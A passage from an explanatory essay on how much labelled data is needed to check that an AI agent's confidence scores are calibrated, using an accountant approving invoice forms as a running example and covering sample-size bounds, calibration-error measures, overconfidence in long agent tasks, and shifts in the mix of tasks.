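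Alignment between the AI's confidence and the person's own might help with that learning. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people can learn the best policy more efficiently when the two are perfectly aligned. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person can find strategies guaranteed to benefit from an AI's predictions if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's own. An agent that reads numbers well but has little information about suppliers could therefore suit an accountant with the opposite strengths.

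Some private information is easy to combine with the agent's scores. Suppose a form has a whole-answer score of 0.85, its account number has a score of 0.88, and the accountant confirms the number by phoning the supplier. The form can't be entirely right unless the account number is right, so

P(every field is right | the account number is right) = 0.85 / 0.88 ≈ 0.966.

This holds no matter how the errors depend on each other, as long as both scores are calibrated among forms with this pair of scores. The form was below her threshold of 0.9 before the call, and now she can approve it without checking the other fields. She needed both the whole-answer score and the field score to work that out.

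## How much labelled data does each kind of calibration need?

The accountant's calculation after the phone call works only if both scores are calibrated. To check this, someone has to compare the scores with past forms whose errors are known. The number of forms needed depends heavily on the kind of calibration.

Suppose a developer wants to check that forms scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. With n independent forms at that score, the observed share of correct forms has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). A margin of two percentage points requires about 860 forms. The table applies that figure to every average the developer has to check on ten-field forms, assuming the forms are spread evenly across the scores and groups.

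| What the developer checks | Averages | Labelled forms |
|---|---|---|
| One approver's loss, for "approve" and "review" | 2 | about 1,700 |
| Whole-answer score, at ten score levels | 10 | about 8,600 |
| Each field's score, at ten score levels | 100 | about 8,600 |
| Whole-answer score, at ten levels in each of 20 groups | 200 | about 172,000 |
| Full distribution, if each field's score has only three levels | 59,049 | about 51 million |

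These are rough figures. Estimating an average nearer 50% takes more forms, and fitting a smooth curve through the scores takes fewer if the curve has the right shape.

Checking each field separately needs as many labelled forms as checking the whole answer, because each form gives only one label per field. Having ten labels per form can reduce the number of forms needed only if the developer pools the fields, and even then errors on the same form may be correlated. If every pair of fields has an error correlation of ρ, the ten labels are equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. That is 5.3 when ρ is 0.1, and one when the errors always occur together.

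Reviewers should still record which fields were wrong. A developer can use that record to work out whether any given event happened, such as "every field is right" or "at most one field is wrong". If reviewers only mark the whole form as wrong, the developer can't tell which fields were wrong.

Reviews also produce labels as a by-product, but only for the forms that were reviewed because of their score. To get labels for the forms she approves without review, the accountant has to pay for checks on a random sample of them.

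Calibrating separately for each group divides the labelled data among the groups. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, calculates that a group with 5% of the cases needs 20 times as many labels as the whole population. This applies if the developer labels cases at random, and deliberately picking cases from the group takes far fewer labels.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that producing scores with an average calibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε² labelled cases, either without groups or with a fixed number of them. If the number of groups grows as the developer asks for more accuracy, it takes about 1/ε³ cases. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many forms to label.

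### The full distribution and one approver's loss

Even if the developer assumed independent errors and allowed only three levels for each field's score, a ten-field form would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible full forecasts. Zhao and colleagues explain that the data needed to certify distribution calibration grows in proportion to the number of different forecasts. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that any test that can tell perfect distribution calibration from a large violation of it needs a number of cases exponential in the number of classes. The ten-field form has 1,024 classes, one for each correctness vector.

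A weaker definition of error makes the task feasible. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) considers, among other options, limiting the largest single error instead of the sum of all errors. This takes roughly 1/ε² labelled cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. But each error is weighted by how often its forecast occurs, so a forecast that applies to one form in 1,000 could be completely wrong and count as an error of only 0.001.

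Decision calibration for every loss with K actions needs a number of labelled cases that is polynomial in K, the number of classes C and 1/ε, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of each. That is reasonable for seven skin diseases, but a form with n yes-or-no parts has 2ⁿ classes. If the number of cases needed were proportional to C, going from 10 parts to 20 would multiply it by 1,024.

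The developer can avoid this growth if there is only one loss and it is known. The accountant's two tests use only two averages, one for each action, whether the form has ten fields or 50.

Estimating two averages still takes a fair amount of data. In the earlier example, the agent predicted 36 faulty forms among the 600 that the accountant approved. Even if the forecast is exactly right on average, the actual number could easily be anywhere from 25 to 47 by chance. At a loss of 10 per faulty form, her actual loss could easily be 110 above or below the predicted 360.

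### Showing that errors are rare

Sometimes a company only wants to show that approved forms are almost never wrong. If the true error rate is η, the chance of finding no errors in n independent forms is (1 − η)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − η).

For an error rate of one in a thousand, the right side is about 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 forms without an error. Lonkar, who derives the formula, also gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n cases without an error.

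| Error rate to rule out | Independent forms needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 forms without an error. A company that wants to allow for one error should plan from the start to check about 4,740 forms.

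The cases must also be independent. The company could collect 3,000 fields from just 300 forms, but if errors within a form always occur together, those fields count as only 300 cases. They would then rule out error rates above 1%, rather than 0.1%. Lonkar similarly warns against counting several invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials.

Setting separate limits for several fields requires still more forms. To have 95% confidence in five limits at once, the company can test each at 99%, which takes 4,603 forms without an error in any of the five fields. Testing whether all five fields are right together takes fewer forms. After 2,995 forms without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the chance of any error on a form is below one in a thousand, and the error rate for each field can't be higher than that.

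### Measuring calibration error

Calibration is harder to check than an error rate because the share of correct answers has to match the score at every score level. The usual measure, binned expected calibration error, can overestimate or underestimate the true calibration error.

Measured calibration error tends to be too high when there is little data. Suppose a bin contains ten forms, all scored 0.9, and such forms are right 90% of the time. The share of correct forms in the bin will differ from 90% by about seven percentage points on average. With 100 forms the average difference is 2.4 points, and with 1,000 it is 0.8. Since the measure ignores the direction of each difference, they add up instead of cancelling. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers a correction for this bias, which reduces the number of samples needed.

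The measure is too low when overconfident and underconfident scores fall in the same bin. Suppose half the forms in the bin from 0.9 to 1 score 0.91 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half score 0.99 and are right 92% of the time. The average score and the accuracy are both 95%, so the measured error is zero. Someone who reviews only forms scoring below 0.95 would approve the less accurate half and review the more accurate half.

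Narrower bins hide less miscalibration but contain fewer cases, so their estimates are noisier. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* shows that with T cases, the best compromise uses about T^(1/3) bins and leaves an error of about T^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data.

Wang's version of this limit also depends on how often the model is wrong. If L measures how quickly the calibration gap can change with the score, and ε is the model's error rate, the uncertainty with n labels is about

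(Lε/n)^(1/3).

On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Wang puts this limit at about 0.028 for a model that gets 16% of them wrong, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. For an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and is tested on 1,000 forms, the formula with L = 1 gives a limit of 0.037. A reported calibration error of 0.02 from such a test doesn't show much, because it is below that limit.

Rarer errors lower this limit, but they also make smaller gaps matter. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, a calibration gap of one point is as large as the error rate itself. Wang shows that no method can detect a gap of that size with far fewer than 1/ε labels, which here is 100. A guarantee takes much more data. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), which studies yes-or-no predictions, reports that its best method needs about 10 million samples to certify the calibration error to within roughly 0.01.

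Choosing which cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed. With 2,000 labels on cases chosen by confidence level, Wang estimated the calibration error of three language models on MMLU to within about one percentage point.

Wang also proves that a model's own outputs can't replace labels in the worst case, since a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one can produce the same answers and scores. Wang extends this conclusion to language models that judge other models. That conclusion seems too pessimistic if someone has measured the judge's accuracy, though measuring it also takes labels.

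### Measuring what miscalibration costs

An approver may not need to know the calibration error. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6. The event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6. The calibration error is 0.2, but an approver with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the scores wouldn't change any decision.

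If the score and the true frequency q fall on opposite sides of an approver's threshold t, and a wrong approval loses L, the extra loss per form is

L × |q − t|.

With a threshold of 0.9 and a loss of 10, the accountant loses nothing extra if forms scored 0.5 are right only 20% of the time, because she reviews them either way. But if forms scored 0.93 are right 88% of the time, she loses an extra 0.2 on each, even though the gap is only five points. She should therefore use most of her labels on forms that score close to her threshold.

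Hu and Wu's *Calibration Decision Loss* (CDL) is the largest average gain that anyone could get from having the scores corrected, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

(calibration error)² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × calibration error.

A small calibration error can therefore do little harm to anyone, but a larger one may also do little harm. If the error is 0.05, CDL could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.1.

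Estimating CDL from a finite sample requires further assumptions. If every form has a slightly different score, each score occurs only once in the sample, so a "correction" could change the score of every right form to 1 and of every wrong form to 0. Even perfectly calibrated scores would then seem to need large corrections, however many forms the developer labelled.

Gopalan and colleagues solve this by limiting the corrections. If a correction must keep the scores in order, testing for losses to within ε takes about 1/ε² labelled cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. For someone with one threshold, such a correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. The accountant can do a version of this test by sorting past forms by score and adding up what she would have lost at each possible threshold. If another threshold would have done clearly better than 0.9, the scores are miscalibrated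 in a way that matters to her.

This test misses errors that a single threshold can't fix. For example, if duplicate invoices get the highest scores because they look familiar, the best policy might be to approve forms scoring between 0.90 and 0.97 and review those above. Gopalan and colleagues' theory also covers corrections that allow a few separate score ranges, but these need more labelled data as the number of ranges grows.

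*Testable and Actionable Calibration* keeps all possible corrections but has people round the score before using it. Many forms then share each rounded score, so the sample shows how often those forms are right. The paper's measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), sets how coarsely to round by balancing the rounding error against the measured loss.

| Measure | Whom a low value protects | Estimation error with T cases |
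|---|---|---|
| CDL | Everyone | Doesn't shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Those who would only use order-preserving corrections | about T^(−1/2) |
| Binned calibration error | Everyone who rounds the score first | about T^(−1/3) |
| SCDL | Everyone who rounds the score first | about T^(−1/2), times a logarithm |

SCDL estimates varied least from sample to sample in most of the paper's experimental settings. Unlike the cutoff error, SCDL also tracked people's losses when the best correction reordered the scores.

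The guarantee is too loose to help the accountant much. If SCDL is at most α, a person who rounds as instructed can lose up to 4α of the range of possible payoffs. With α = 0.02 and losses of up to 10, that is 0.8 per form, almost as much as a review. This limit has to cover people with any number of actions. It applies to *swap regret*, which is how much someone could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever they took it. The accountant has only two actions, so she can check her swap regret directly from her two averages.

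### Scores during a long task

An agent that gives its chance of success at every step produces many scores but only one outcome per attempt. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this case, the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*. It pairs the score at each checkpoint with the final outcome, pools all the pairs and computes the usual binned error.

An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B made 300 attempts at HotpotQA questions, which gave 954 checkpoints. The error pooled across all checkpoints was 0.125. The agent's confidence was 16.6 points too low at the first step, but it rose at each step until it was 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the checkpoints together cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Someone deciding whether to stop a struggling agent would rely on those late scores.

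Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their experiments. They also compared the agents' confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. In the table, a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Agent and task | Early gap | Late gap | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 | higher than step number | 0.495 |
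| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence ranked attempts better than the step number did for Gemini. It may have done slightly better for the first Qwen agent too, but that difference could be chance. It did much worse than the step number on ALFWorld, where long attempts usually fail. The Llama agent's stated confidence ranked attempts worse than random. Recalibration brought its pooled error below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same score.

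The 954 checkpoints share 300 outcomes, so Lin and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole attempts. Late steps have less data, and only 15 attempts reached the sixth. For such small groups, they recommend reporting the average score minus the success rate, which needs fewer cases than a binned error and shows whether the scores are too high or too low.

On HotpotQA, a recalibration fitted to just 25 labelled attempts reduced the pooled error about three quarters of the time, and one fitted to 200 almost always did. Neither made the confidence score better at separating successes from failures.

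### When the mix of tasks changes

All these guarantees describe the cases the developer sampled, so a whole-answer score can lose its calibration when some kinds of form become more common. In the earlier example, 94% of short forms and 55% of long ones were entirely right, so a constant score of 0.74 was calibrated when half the forms were short. If 80% of the forms are long, only about 63% will be entirely right, and the constant score will be 11 points too high, while separate scores of 0.94 for short forms and 0.55 for long ones will still be calibrated.

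Pooled part scores have the same weakness. The score of 0.75 for both amounts and currencies was calibrated only because the two were equally common. Scores calibrated separately for each kind of part stay calibrated when the proportions of those kinds change. Top-label calibration also holds if the agent starts recommending "dispute" more often, as long as those recommendations are right as often as before at each score.

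Decision calibration can fail when the mix of forms changes, even if the approver's losses stay the same. Of the accountant's 600 approved forms, 300 had a forecast loss of 0.4 each and 300 had a forecast loss of 0.8 each. Suppose all 36 faulty forms were in the second group, so 12% of that group was faulty. If the mix shifts to 100 and 500, the agent predicts a total loss of 440, but she can expect to lose 600.

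If only the proportions of the groups change, the developer can correct for it without new labels by weighting each group's past results by its new share. This doesn't work after an update to the agent, or for a supplier whose invoices use a template unlike any in the sample, even if the sample had 2,995 forms and no errors.

Lonkar recommends monitoring document types and image quality, which requires no labels, and checking a fresh sample when either changes. Wang suggests giving each test an expiry date. If calibration error typically grows by one percentage point a month and the company can tolerate three, it should repeat the test at least every three months.
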